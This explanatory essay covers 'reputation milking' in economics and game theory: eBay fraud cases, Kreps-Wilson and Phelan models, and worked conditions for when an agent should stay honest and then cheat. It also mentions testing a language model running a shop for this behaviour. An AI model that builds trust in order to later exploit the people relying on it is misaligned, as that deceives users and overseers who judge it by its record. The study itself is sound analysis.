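# Reputation milking: when learning agents build trust and then exploit it

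## What does it mean to build a reputation and then exploit it?

Reputation milking is the practice of behaving well to gain trust and then exploiting the people who give it. For example, a seller in an online market might ship a few dozen cheap items promptly, collect good ratings, and then list expensive laptops, take the payments and send nothing. Economists were writing about the practice by 1980, focusing on firms and their brand names. Computer scientists began studying it later, when they started to design markets in which programs trade with one another.

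Real cases appeared early in the history of online auctions. InternetNews' *eBay, Feds Investigate Auction Fraud* (2000) describes a seller, or a group of sellers, who reportedly built up positive feedback through valid auctions and then failed to deliver many of the electronic goods they listed next. eBay received about 150 complaints, closed the accounts and called in federal investigators.

The same trick works in simulation. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, built an artificial marketplace in which buyers picked the sellers with the highest trust scores. They programmed 250 of the sellers to be honest on small sales, cheat on large ones, and keep the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a floor. Under four of the five scoring systems they tried, these sellers earned between 26% and 125% more than honest ones. Under the fifth, which scales each change in a seller's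 standing to the value of the sale, they earned about a third as much as honest sellers. Cheats of one kind or another made up two thirds of the sellers, a large share, but Kerr and Cohen picked the cheats' settings more or less arbitrarily and did not try to tune them.

### The basic terms

An agent here is a person, firm or program that makes choices in a market. Its score, s, is a public number between 0 and 1 that summarises its past conduct. eBay shows something similar. Tadelis explains in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that the site displays a seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones, alongside the percentage of positive ratings over the last twelve months.

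A score matters only where there is partner choice, meaning that agents decide whom to deal with, so that a better score brings more or better dealings. The people choosing cannot see what an agent will do after they have paid, or what sort of agent it is. Economists usually reduce the second problem to two types of agent, a committed type that always behaves well and an opportunistic type that behaves well only when it benefits from doing so.

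How much an opportunist cares about its score depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, β, measures its concern for the future as a number between 0 and 1, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now.

Tadelis combines these ideas in an example with two months of trade. A buyer pays $15 in advance for something that costs the seller $5 to ship, so the seller makes $10 by shipping it and $15 by keeping the money. More than 60% of sellers are honest, which is enough to make the purchase a reasonable gamble. In the second month, an opportunistic seller has no future sales to protect, so she cheats. In the first month, she can either cheat at once for $15 and never sell again, or ship the goods for $10 and cheat next month for another $15, which is worth 15β to her today. Waiting is better whenever β is above one third. A seller who cares only about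 profit will then be honest in the first month in order to cheat in the second, and until she cheats, buyers can't tell her from a committed type.

An agent exploits a good score, or cashes it in, when it takes a one-time gain at the expense of a partner who relied on that score. The crudest way is to defect outright, as Tadelis's seller does. A firm can also keep delivering but let the quality drop, which customers may take a while to notice. An agent that is about to leave the market can take as many payments as possible and disappear. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and think it very hard to fix, since a departing seller no longer needs a good name. Finally, an agent can make a hard demand without breaking any promise. It waits until the partner depends on it, then insists on terms much more favorable to itself than the partner expected, as when a supplier doubles its price after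 a factory has been fitted around its parts.

An agent can build a reputation and then exploit it without having planned to from the start. It is enough that the later gain was a foreseeable use of the earlier good conduct. The agent can also repeat the cycle after the betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) discuss a "con-man attack" on trust systems, in which a cheat regains a high trust value by cooperating repeatedly, misuses it, and starts over.

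### A running example

Suppose an agent with reputation score s gets business in proportion to s. Each round it either plays honestly, which pays m·s, or exploits its customers, which pays (m + g)·s. Here m is the ordinary profit and g is the extra from cheating. If m = 1 and g = 0.5, an agent with a score of 0.8 earns 0.8 from an honest round and 1.2 from an exploiting one.

After each round the score moves:

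- after honest play it becomes (1 − λ)s + λ
- after exploiting it becomes (1 − λ)s

The recency weight, λ, is the share of the new score that comes from the latest act, and the rest comes from the old score. With λ = 0.1, the agent at 0.8 rises to 0.82 if it is honest and falls to 0.72 if it exploits. From 0.72, it needs four honest rounds to get back above 0.8. Whether the extra 0.4 from exploiting was worth the drop depends on how patient the agent is and how fast the score moves.

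Under a second selection rule, customers deal with an agent only if its score is at or above a cut-off, c, of 0.9, so the amount of business no longer rises smoothly with the score. At or above the cut-off, the payoffs are the same as before. Below it, the agent earns nothing, though it can still repair its score by doing honest work for no profit. This rule greatly changes how much an agent loses when it exploits. With λ = 0.1, an agent at 0.95 that exploits once drops to 0.855 and then has to work honestly for four rounds without profit before customers return. An agent with a perfect score of 1 drops to exactly 0.9 and loses no customers.

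The customers in this model are deliberately simple. They follow the score and, unlike Tadelis's buyers, do not reason about types. This leaves out much of human suspicion but keeps the agent's problem small enough to solve by hand.

### What milking can be confused with

An agent can profit from its good reputation without milking it. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who sold matched lots under his own name and under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name. Nobody lost anything by this, because the buyers paid for a lower risk and got it.

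*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) explains why a premium of this kind has to exist. A new firm must at first sell good products at the price of bad ones, because nobody knows yet that they are good, and the later premium compensates it for this. Shapiro also argues that without the premium, a firm would prefer to "milk its reputation" by cutting quality to the minimum, pocketing the difference and leaving the market.

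In Shapiro's model, the smallest premium that prevents this is the interest rate per period times the difference in cost between the good product and the worst one firms may sell. Suppose a good item costs $10 to make, the worst costs $6, and interest is 5% per period. The good item must then sell for $10.20. A firm that cheats once and quits makes $4.20. A firm that stays honest makes 20 cents now and in every later period, which at 5% interest is also worth $4.20. This calculation assumes that reputation equals last period's quality. Shapiro also considers a reputation that mixes the old reputation with the latest quality, as the score in the running example does, and finds that slower updating requires a larger premium. A fair premium and the temptation to milk are hard to separate because both come from the firm's reputation. Earning the premium fairly differs from milking in that the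 customer gets what the reputation led her to expect.

Customers sometimes don't get what they expected even when the seller isn't being opportunistic. Parcels go missing, and a seller can misdescribe a coin in good faith. A seller's circumstances can also change. If she moves away from a nearby shipping depot, her deliveries may become permanently slower. Her long run of good ratings followed by a run of bad ones would look much the same from outside as a planned fraud.

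We can tell these apart by what the bad conduct varies with. Parcels should get lost about as often for a seller with a perfect record as for one with a mediocre record. A milker's failures depend on her own score, because she delivers while it is climbing and stops once it is high enough to exploit. They also depend on the stakes, so she ships the $10 toys but not the $580 laptops. Finally, they depend on the time left, since a seller who plans to close her account next week has little use for the ratings she would earn next month.

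Each of these signs can mislead. A seller with an excellent score gets more orders and may become careless because she is overworked. Expensive items may be harder to describe and ship. The most convincing test would change only the score or the number of rounds left. This is difficult with human sellers but much easier with a trading program or a language model running a shop, because a researcher can run the same agent twice from the same starting point and show it a different score each time.

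### Evidence from eBay sellers

The most detailed evidence about people comes from sellers' histories on eBay. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) collected the complete feedback records of 819 sellers who were selling one of four standard goods (a gold coin, a set of silver proof coins, an IBM laptop or a Beanie Baby) between October 2002 and March 2003. They had no direct record of past sales, so they used ratings as a stand-in. About 41% of the sales they could check had produced a rating, and a seller's record did not predict which sales were rated. The median seller had received only one negative rating in her whole career.

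Among laptop sellers, sales grew by about 7% a week in the month before the first negative rating and shrank by about 7% a week in the month after. The drop was similar or larger for the other three goods. The journal version, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010), gives the change as +5% to −8%. Later negative ratings did little damage to sales.

A decline in the sellers' service could explain both the negative ratings and the lost sales. To check, Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at 41 cases in which a buyer had clearly clicked the wrong button, leaving a negative rating beside a comment such as "Good transaction." Sales growth fell after these too, from about +14% to −12% a week, so the rating itself seems to matter. This is slightly at odds with the postcard experiment, in which Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings made no difference to what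 buyers would pay a new seller. But that experiment measured price rather than the number of sales, and part of the fall in sales may come from discouraged sellers who list fewer items.

Sellers' conduct changed as well. Laptop sellers made 93 sales on average before their first negative rating and only 59 more before the second. Cabral and Hortaçsu tested whether buyers had just become quicker to complain, and found little sign of it. Buyers who left first complaints were no more prone to criticize than those who left later ones. A student who read pairs of complaints without knowing the order judged the second one nastier 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

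They explain the pattern with a model of committed and opportunistic sellers. An opportunist with a spotless record works hard to protect it. Once the record is broken, buyers are almost sure she is an opportunist, so she has less reputation left to protect and makes less effort. Her conduct therefore depends on her own score, which counts against explaining the pattern as pure accident. But this is not quite milking, because she reduces her effort after losing her good reputation, whereas a milker exploits a reputation that is still good.

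In January 2004 Cabral and Hortaçsu checked which sellers were still trading. Among those who had stopped, 4.38% of the last 25 ratings were negative or neutral, against 1.61% over their whole careers. That is about one bad rating in the final 25, when their career rate would predict less than half that, so the typical seller did not leave after a large fraud. A few may have, such as one with 22,755 positive ratings who received 11 negative ones in her last 25 sales. The average also leaves out sellers whose accounts had vanished from the site. That group could well include the worst offenders, since eBay closed accounts in the Van Nuys case.

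Cabral and Hortaçsu offer two explanations for these last weeks. Some sellers may have built up a reputation, decided to leave, and cheated on the way out. Or something in their lives may have changed, their service got worse, and the complaints discouraged them into quitting. Both would produce the same pattern of ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu say that anecdotes support deliberate cheating in many cases, but that it would take more research to separate the two explanations. Their own data included ratings but not prices, so they could not check whether the final complaints were mostly about expensive items.

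## When does it pay to cash in?

An agent that cares only about profit should exploit its customers when the extra money it makes now is worth more than the business it loses later. The running example is simple enough that we can compare the two amounts exactly.

### The condition in the running example

An agent with score s that exploits once gains g·s more in that round than an honest one. Its next score is then lower by λ than honest play would have made it. If the agent is honest from then on, this gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ every round. Two rounds later the score is λ(1 − λ) lower than it would have been, three rounds later λ(1 − λ)² lower, and so on. Each round's gap has to be multiplied by m to get the lost profit, and by β once for every round of delay. The whole series adds up to

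cost of exploiting once = mβλ / (1 − β(1 − λ))

This loss does not depend on the score s, but the gain does, so the temptation to exploit grows with the score. An agent at 0.9 loses exactly as much by exploiting as an agent at 0.3, but it gains three times as much because it has three times the business to cheat.

The temptation peaks at a perfect score, where the gain is g. Lasting honesty is therefore the best policy exactly when g is no larger than the cost above, which rearranges to

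λ ≥ g(1 − β) / (β(m − g))

With m = 1, g = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the threshold for λ is about 0.053. At λ = 0.10, exploiting loses the agent 0.655 and gains it at most 0.5, so it stays honest. At λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.487, just under the maximum gain, so staying honest is no longer always the best choice. An agent that meant to be honest afterward would gain from exploiting once its score passed about 0.974. Starting from 0.8, it would take about forty honest rounds to reach that score, during which nobody could tell it from an agent that would never exploit.

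Patience matters as much as how quickly the score changes. An agent with β = 0.9 would exploit even at λ = 0.10, where the cost of exploiting is only 0.474. One with β = 0.99 would stay honest even at λ = 0.05, where the cost is 0.832. The fraction (1 − β)/β in the condition is the interest rate per round implied by β, about 5.3% when β is 0.95. Shapiro's premium for honest firms also depends on the interest rate, because a firm, like the agent here, is comparing a lump sum now with an income later.

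No value of λ works once g is greater than βm. Even at λ = 1, where the score reflects only the latest act, a cheat loses just one round of business and then has a perfect score again. That round is worth βm, or 0.95 here, so a g of 1 would beat any recency weight. (Honest agents have accidents too, so a designer can't simply set λ as high as possible.)

A cut-off strongly deters agents just above it but does much less to deter those at the top, who have the most to gain from exploiting. With λ = 0.10 and a cut-off of 0.9, an agent at 0.95 that exploits faces four unpaid rounds of repair and slightly less business afterward, which bring its cost to about 3.74, against a gain of 0.475. An agent with a perfect score keeps its customers, so its cost is still 0.655.

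### Waiting for a bigger prize

So far every round has offered the same g. Suppose instead that one round in twenty, at random, offers a g of 2 and the rest still offer 0.5, with λ = 0.10. The agent now does best by being honest in the ordinary rounds and exploiting in the rare large ones, unless its score has fallen below about 0.36. Exploiting reduces its later earnings by about 0.72, a little more than before, because a lower score also shrinks the large prizes still to come. That loss is still well below 2. Kerr and Cohen programmed their sellers to behave this way, but here the behavior follows from maximizing profit.

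In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) studied this kind of waiting in wartime deception. He considers double agents, cracked codes and new weapons, which all lose much of their value once the enemy learns about them. A government that holds one has to decide whether to risk it now or save it for something more important.

He illustrates the choice with a die, and his figures fit the following game. Each roll sets the stakes in dollars. A player who uses the secret advantage wins the amount rolled, but half the time the secret gets out and the game ends. A player who holds back keeps the secret but loses half the amount rolled. Using the advantage on every roll earns $7 on average. Using it only on a three or higher earns $8.25, the most any such rule can earn. Waiting for a five or six earns $6, and waiting for a six alone loses $3 because the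 losses while waiting exceed the winnings.

Three is the right place to start because using the advantage instead of holding back is worth one and a half times the roll, and it puts at risk half of the game's future value, or about $4.13. Using it on a two is worth only $3, while using it on a three is worth $4.50. Axelrod proves that in models of this type the best rule always has a threshold below which the player waits.

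Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, apply the model to secret flaws in an opponent's software. They separate two probabilities that the dice game leaves implicit. Stealth is the chance that a resource still works after its owner uses it, and persistence is the chance that an unused resource still works next time. Waiting is the better choice when stealth is low, persistence is high and large stakes are rare. If we think of a good reputation as such a resource, a seller whom one fraud would ruin gains most by saving it for a large fraud, while a seller who expects to lose her account soon anyway gains most by cheating now.

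The two works seem to disagree about what to do when the stakes never vary. In the cyber model, the owner should use the resource as soon and for as long as possible, whereas Axelrod suggests writing treaties in stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever has an occasion to break them. The advice differs because an unused software flaw brings its owner no benefit, while a country that keeps a treaty continues to benefit from it, as an honest seller continues to make sales. Equal stakes protect a treaty only if those benefits are large enough, which is the same condition as in the running example.

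### Victims who suspect an enemy

The customers in the running example never ask why an agent has been so honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who do. One person has to rely on another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge whether he is reliable only from his conduct.

Suppose an officer gets reports from an informant about which of two roads a convoy will take. The informant may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She learns whether each report was true only after acting on it. A friend tells the truth. An enemy has to choose when to lie, because he would be exposed at once if he lied at the first chance and would never harm her if he always told the truth.

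A version with two reports and simple numbers shows how the informant chooses. The officer believes there is an 80% chance that he is a friend. She can commit fully to one road or divide her forces. Her loss, which is also the enemy's gain, is the stakes times the square of her error.

- If she is certain that a report is true, she commits fully, and a lie costs her the whole stakes.
- If she knows he is an enemy, she ignores him and divides her forces evenly, which costs her a quarter of the stakes.
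- In the last round she expects an enemy to lie, since he won't need her trust again. She puts 80% of her forces on the road he names, and a lie costs her 0.64 of the stakes.

Now suppose the first report has stakes of 1 and the second has stakes of 3. If the enemy lies at once, he gains 1 now and 0.75 later, when the officer ignores him. If he tells the truth first, he gains nothing now and 1.92 later, so he is better off telling the truth. The officer is therefore right to trust his first report completely, even though she knows he might be an enemy.

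If both reports have stakes of 1, the enemy can't be so patient. If she trusted his first report completely, he would lie. But if she expected every enemy to lie in the first report, a true one would convince her that he was a friend, so an enemy would tell the truth to gain her trust. The only stable outcome is for him to lie at random, about 83% of the time. When he tells the truth, her confidence that he is a friend rises from 80% to 96%. If the first report's stakes are at least 1.25 times the second's, he always lies.

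An enemy in Sobel's theory gives true reports while the larger prizes are still ahead, and the officer benefits from them. The enemy lies when the current stakes are large compared with those still to come, or when little time remains. Sobel uses this to explain why people can sustain long arrangements without binding contracts, and when one of them does better to "cash in on his reputation."

The same pattern appears when there is no last round. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may have secretly begun to read a target's messages. It opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve and says the hardest part was hiding this, which meant not using it for most of the match. In the model, each round in which the spy does nothing makes the target less suspicious and more open, which increases what the spy can gain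 by acting. In every round, there is some chance that the spy acts. Once suspicion falls below a level that depends on how much the target loses by disguising its moves, the target stops disguising them and a spy who can read the messages is certain to act.

In these models, a betrayal exposes the traitor at once. In *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013), opponents see an informed player's actions only through random noise, so he can use up his advantage gradually. When the noise is heavy or the player is impatient, he uses his advantage as freely as he would in a one-round game. A low λ has a similar effect in the running example, since each bad act lowers the score only slightly.

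### When everyone knows which round is last

An enemy with one report left will lie, and that affects what he does earlier. Two 1982 papers worked out how far back the effect reaches. Both start from a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten about a chain store with branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either starts a costly price war or shares the market.

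If everyone reasons backward from the last town, the chain never fights, even though fighting the early rivals to frighten the later ones seems sensible. After the twentieth town there are no more rivals to frighten, so the chain will share the market there. The nineteenth rival knows that a price war in her town can't change that, so she expects the chain to share with her too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. By the same argument, a seller shouldn't be able to build a reputation for honesty either. If she is certain to cheat her last customer, she has no reputation to protect with the one before, or with anyone earlier.

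Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that a small doubt is enough to stop this reasoning. In their model, the rivals think the chain might enjoy price wars. In the main numerical case, a rival stays out if she thinks a fight is more likely than not. Even if she sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys price wars, she will stay out as long as more than ten towns remain, because a chain that hates them would still fight her to keep later rivals guessing.

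This chain wants a reputation for toughness, but Kreps and Wilson say their analysis also applies to a firm's reputation for good products. For example, a seller might meet twenty customers one after another. An honest sale earns her 1, cheating earns her 1.5, and she doesn't discount the future. There is a 10% chance she is a committed type. Each customer can see how she treated earlier customers, and buys if he thinks the chance of honest treatment is at least 50%. The table follows an opportunistic seller who has been honest so far.

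| Customers left, including this one | Customer's belief that she is committed | Chance that an opportunist is honest if he buys |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

The opportunist is always honest for the first sixteen sales, so the customers learn nothing about her type and still think it 90% likely that she is an opportunist. They buy anyway because they know that even an opportunist will treat them well at this stage.

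With four customers left, she starts to randomize. If she were certain to be honest, the next customer would still put the chance of a committed seller at 10%, which is too low for him to buy this late in the game. If she were certain to cheat, honesty would prove that a seller was committed, so an opportunist would want to be honest. She therefore cheats just often enough that each honest sale raises her reputation to the level the next customer needs. The last three customers are undecided, and each buys only one third of the time. Once one of them refuses, she can't win over the rest. An opportunist who reaches the last sale always cheats.

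Making the game longer doesn't change how it ends. With 200 customers, the opportunist would be honest with the first 196. An observer could therefore predict when she will cheat much better from the number of customers left than from the length of her good record. This holds only if she cares enough about the future. If her β were below one third, she would cheat the first customer who bought. The threshold is the same in Tadelis's example of two months' trade, because the profits from honesty and cheating are in the same proportion.

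In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) find the same pattern in a model with many kinds of firm and many kinds of rival. They also show that even a very small chance that the firm always fights is enough to limit entry. Suppose every rival can earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn from peaceful entry. If rivals believe there is about one chance in a thousand that the firm always fights, a firm that does always fight will face at most four entries, however many markets it has. One chance in a million raises the limit to nine, and one in a billion raises it to fourteen.

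Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often or sooner. They suggest that people who move around a lot may have less reason to build a reputation for honesty.

The chain has a reputation to keep up even if every rival knows that it dislikes price wars, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Kreps and Wilson credit this observation to Milgrom.

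Two features of these models limit how well they apply to real markets. The first is that a single lapse destroys the reputation completely. Kreps and Wilson admit that this helps their result, and remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. A single lapse barely lowers a score with a recency weight of 0.05, so the agent in the running example may keep exploiting indefinitely.

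Much also depends on exactly what the customers are unsure about. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9*, a set of slides for an MIT course, that a small chance of a chain that always gives in would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing what the players are unsure about. The prediction of a late betrayal also assumes that customers can reason backward from the end as well as the seller can.

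### Very patient agents

If there is no last round, we can no longer use these models to predict when the betrayal will come. Milgrom and Roberts show that in an endless version of the chain-store game where rivals have no doubts about the chain, many outcomes are stable, including one where the chain fights every rival and one where it never fights.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) narrows this range by bringing the doubt back. In its model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom can see all earlier play. There is a strategy she would most like to commit to publicly, which for a seller would usually be honest dealing. If the opponents see any chance that she is committed to it, her payoff is above a minimum in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only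 their own). As her β approaches 1, that minimum approaches what she would earn if everyone knew she was committed.

Wolitzky gives a short proof. To see how it works, suppose customers think there is one chance in a thousand that a seller is committed to honesty. They place a full order if they think the chance of honest treatment is at least one half. Otherwise they place a small trial order, which earns her nothing but shows everyone how she behaves.

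Suppose the seller decides to be honest every time. Whenever a wary customer gets honest treatment, he and all later customers are surprised, and by Bayes' rule the probability they assign to her being committed more than doubles. That probability starts at one in a thousand, so it can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, which means at most nine customers can be wary. Even if they are the first nine she meets, a seller with β = 0.99 still collects about 91% of what a seller known to be committed would earn. With β = 0.999 she collects 99%, but with β = 0.95 only 63%. Since she could always choose to be honest every time, she earns at least this much in any equilibrium.

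This example depends on the trial orders. If wary customers stayed away, she could not show that she would have treated them well. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs to be modified when the players don't move at the same time, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. The agent in the running example avoids this problem because it can repair its score through unpaid work even when it has no customers.

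A minimum payoff also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The seller can earn at least this much by always being honest, but she may earn more by cheating occasionally. Wolitzky explains that when customers see her conduct imperfectly, they will blame one bad result after a long run of good ones on bad luck, so she can cheat without losing much. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved a theorem in 2004 which implies that, under fairly general conditions, such lapses eventually destroy an opportunist's reputation.

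This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a seller's discounted earnings depend mostly on the early rounds (roughly the first twenty when β = 0.95), and her reputation can wear away after that. If customers can see only her recent conduct, she may instead cycle between building trust and betraying it.

The guarantee also assumes that each customer deals with her only once. A partner who expects a long relationship can suspect that she will behave well until he relies on her and then exploit him. Her past honesty can't remove this suspicion, because an agent with that plan would have been honest too. Wolitzky shows that the guarantee can therefore fail against a patient partner, even if the agent is far more patient. Noise can restore the guarantee. When neither side sees the other's conduct perfectly, every kind of situation eventually comes up, including those in which the partner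 relies on her, so he can learn how she behaves then too.

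## Why would an agent rebuild trust and betray it again?

An agent that openly cheats proves that it is an opportunist, because a committed type never cheats. In Kreps and Wilson's models, where the game has a known end, cheating once permanently destroys the agent's reputation. To betray people again, the agent needs them to trust it again, which is hard to explain if they remember the first betrayal and know that its character can't change.

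### Noise does not save a reputation

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist can't pass off her betrayals as accidents forever. In their model, one long-lived player meets a succession of partners, who see noisy evidence of everything she has done. If she is an opportunist, then in every Nash equilibrium the partners' belief that she is committed falls to zero in the long run, however patient she is.

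Suppose an honest sale turns out well 90% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. An opportunist who cheats one customer in ten will have good results 86% of the time. When customers are 99% sure that she is committed to honesty, a bad result lowers their confidence only to 98.6%, so cheating once does little damage to her reputation. But suppose she keeps cheating at this rate, and customers know that opportunists do this. After about 1,150 sales on average, they will go from 99% sure that she is committed to 99% sure that she isn't.

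She could avoid this only by behaving exactly like a committed type forever. But customers would then expect honest treatment from both types, and a bad result would not change what they did next. She would have no reason to stay honest, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

The theorem applies only when customers have noisy evidence of what she does. If everyone can see her actions exactly, she can keep a good reputation permanently, because cheating even once would expose her and customers could punish her from then on. With noisy evidence, she can build a reputation and wear it away, but she can't keep doing so forever. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing people's doubts about who they are dealing with.

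*Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), traces the result to the fact that a Bayesian reasoner with unlimited informative evidence will eventually learn anything that stays fixed. The survey also describes models in which a reputation can last or return because the agent's type can change, the evidence is limited, or the people reasoning about the agent have the wrong idea of how it behaves.

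### When the agent may have changed

*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) studies an agent whose type can change. In each round, households first decide whether to produce anything. A committed government then takes a fixed, low tax, while an opportunistic one can take the same tax or seize everything. Between rounds, one type of government may replace the other, and households can't see when this happens.

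Suppose each household can make a good worth 1 at a cost of 0.4, and the tax is 20%. A household gains 0.4 if the government only taxes it and loses 0.4 if the government seizes the good, so it produces only if it thinks the chance of a seizure is at most one half. Each round, either type of government has a 2% chance of being replaced by the other. The opportunist's β is 0.9, which already includes its chance of losing power.

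If types never changed, an opportunist with these numbers would never seize anything, because taxing every household forever is worth 2 to it. A seizure would bring in only 1, and no household would ever produce again.

With a 2% chance of a change, this no longer holds. After a seizure, households know that they had an opportunist, but also that a committed government may have replaced it since. They cannot then expect opportunists to seize at every chance. If they did, hardly anyone would produce just after a seizure, and there would be almost nothing to take. If a government collected only the tax in that round, households' belief that it was committed would rise from 2% to 98%. Any opportunist would forgo the little it could seize in that round to gain that trust.

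Households can't expect opportunists always to be honest either. If they did, they would all produce, even straight after a seizure. An opportunist would then lose nothing by seizing, so it would seize.

The opportunist therefore has to be unpredictable. It will randomize only if both choices are worth the same to it, and some households will produce while others hold back only if the chance of a seizure is exactly one half. Phelan proves that these conditions lead to a single equilibrium, provided that everyone's behavior depends only on the households' current belief about the government. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

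| Honest rounds since the last seizure | Belief that the government is committed | Chance that an opportunist seizes | Share of households that produce | Overall chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 51% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 58% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 69% | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| 5 or more | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

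Households update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Up to the fourth round, they see an even chance of a seizure, so an honest round doubles their belief that the government is committed. They then multiply the doubled belief by 0.96 and add 0.02 to allow for a possible change in the government's type.

The share of households that produce is whatever makes honesty and betrayal equally attractive to an opportunistic government. Just after a seizure, a quarter of households produce. Seizing their output brings in 0.25 and taxing it brings in 0.05, so the government gives up 0.20 by being honest. If it is honest, 47% of households will produce in the next round instead of 25%. The government could then seize an extra 0.22, which is worth 0.20 now.

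This balance fails once every household produces. The opportunist then gives up 0.80 by staying honest, and honesty can at most keep trust at 100%. Starting the next round with full trust instead of 25% is worth only 0.675 now, so the opportunist seizes everything.

An opportunist that has just done this can still expect future earnings worth about 2.5. That is more than the 2 it would get by taxing everyone forever, so the threat of losing its reputation no longer keeps it honest.

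However, any one attempt to regain full trust will probably fail. An opportunist that has just seized has only about a 3% chance of staying honest for the next four rounds. It can try again after each failure, and a little over 40% of opportunists reach full trust at some point before they lose power. But most betrayals in the model happen while trust is still partial, not after an agent has patiently built a perfect record. The households are right to become more trusting after several honest rounds, because each one makes it more likely that the government is a committed one.

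Phelan argues that three features of this equilibrium loosely fit real governments. Betrayals are erratic, trust returns slowly, and governments that have recently betrayed people are more likely to do so again (50% against 2% in the table). But Phelan does not test the model on data, and notes that it misses a familiar pattern in which people lose trust before the betrayal, possibly because they can see a fiscal crisis coming that will make the government's need for money more urgent.

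The cycle continues even if changes of type are extremely rare. If an opportunist had only a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of being replaced by a committed government, full trust would take nine honest rounds to return instead of four, and 16% of households would still produce just after a seizure. As the chance shrinks toward zero, that share approaches 11%. If the chance were exactly zero, no household would produce after a seizure, because everyone would know that the government is an opportunist and always will be.

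The slow return of trust is a less robust feature of the equilibrium, because it depends on betrayal being more profitable when more people trust the government. Mailath and Samuelson analyze a version where a firm gains the same amount by cheating a customer whether that customer is wary or trusting. With the same β of 0.9, 44% of customers trust the firm right after it cheats, and all of them do after one honest round.

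Phelan describes a second equilibrium in which all households stop producing for a fixed number of rounds after a seizure and then all start again. This deters an opportunist from seizing if the wait is long enough. With a 2% chance of change, the wait is four rounds, and the opportunist loses taxes worth about 0.69, which is less than the 1 it gains by seizing. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, the wait is nine rounds and the loss is about 1.23, which is more than it gains.

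Unseen changes can even make an agent behave better. In another model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, customers worry that a firm may be incompetent, and a competent firm works hard to show that it is competent. If the firm could never be replaced, customers would become so sure of its competence that one more good result would hardly matter, and the firm would stop trying. A small, constant chance that an incompetent firm has taken over keeps customers unsure, so good results still matter. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always works hard.

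Whether a firm rebuilds its reputation can also depend on how customers would learn that it has improved. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality, which customers learn about from occasional events. When the events are breakthroughs that only a good product can produce, the firm may invest while its reputation is low and stop when it is high. When they are breakdowns that only a bad product can suffer, a firm with a ruined reputation may give up. Customers expect it not to invest, so nothing they see will persuade them that it has changed, and investing would waste money.

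### When the record runs out

Trust can also return when everyone knows that an agent's character is fixed, as long as others don't see its old betrayals. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011), customers have to pay to look into a firm's past, so they check only its recent history. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the most thorough customer would find nothing wrong, and then exploits the customers who trust it most. An earlier version, Liu (2006), calls this "reputation renewal" and shows that it happens in every equilibrium of a wide class of such games.

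Mailath and Samuelson give a simplified version of Liu's model in which each customer sees only the seller's latest act. The seller earns 2 from an honest sale to a trusting customer and 3 from cheating one. Wary customers place smaller orders, which earn her 0 if she is honest and 1 if she cheats. A customer is willing to trust her if the chance of honest treatment is at least one half. At least half of all sellers are committed types (Liu's model doesn't need so many).

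In the paper's equilibrium, an opportunist whose last act was honest always cheats. If the opportunist's β is 0.9, the next customer still trusts her 44% of the time, despite seeing that she cheated and knowing what she is. The customer can trust her because an opportunist with a bad record is honest half the time to regain a clean one, which she then exploits by cheating again.

Over many rounds, such a seller is honest only a third of the time. If half of all sellers are committed, about three quarters of the clean records belong to committed ones, so it is reasonable for a customer to trust a clean record. An opportunist who starts with a clean record earns the equivalent of 2 a round, the same as she would earn by always being honest.

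In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), records cover the last few rounds instead of just one. Suppose customers can see a seller's last five sales and she has just cheated someone. For the next five sales, every customer can see this and knows that she is an opportunist. They still trust her more and more as the bad sale gets older, because a clean record is valuable to her, and the closer she gets to one, the more she would lose by cheating and starting again. Once she has made five honest sales in a row, the next customer can't see the old betrayal, trusts her completely, and gets cheated.

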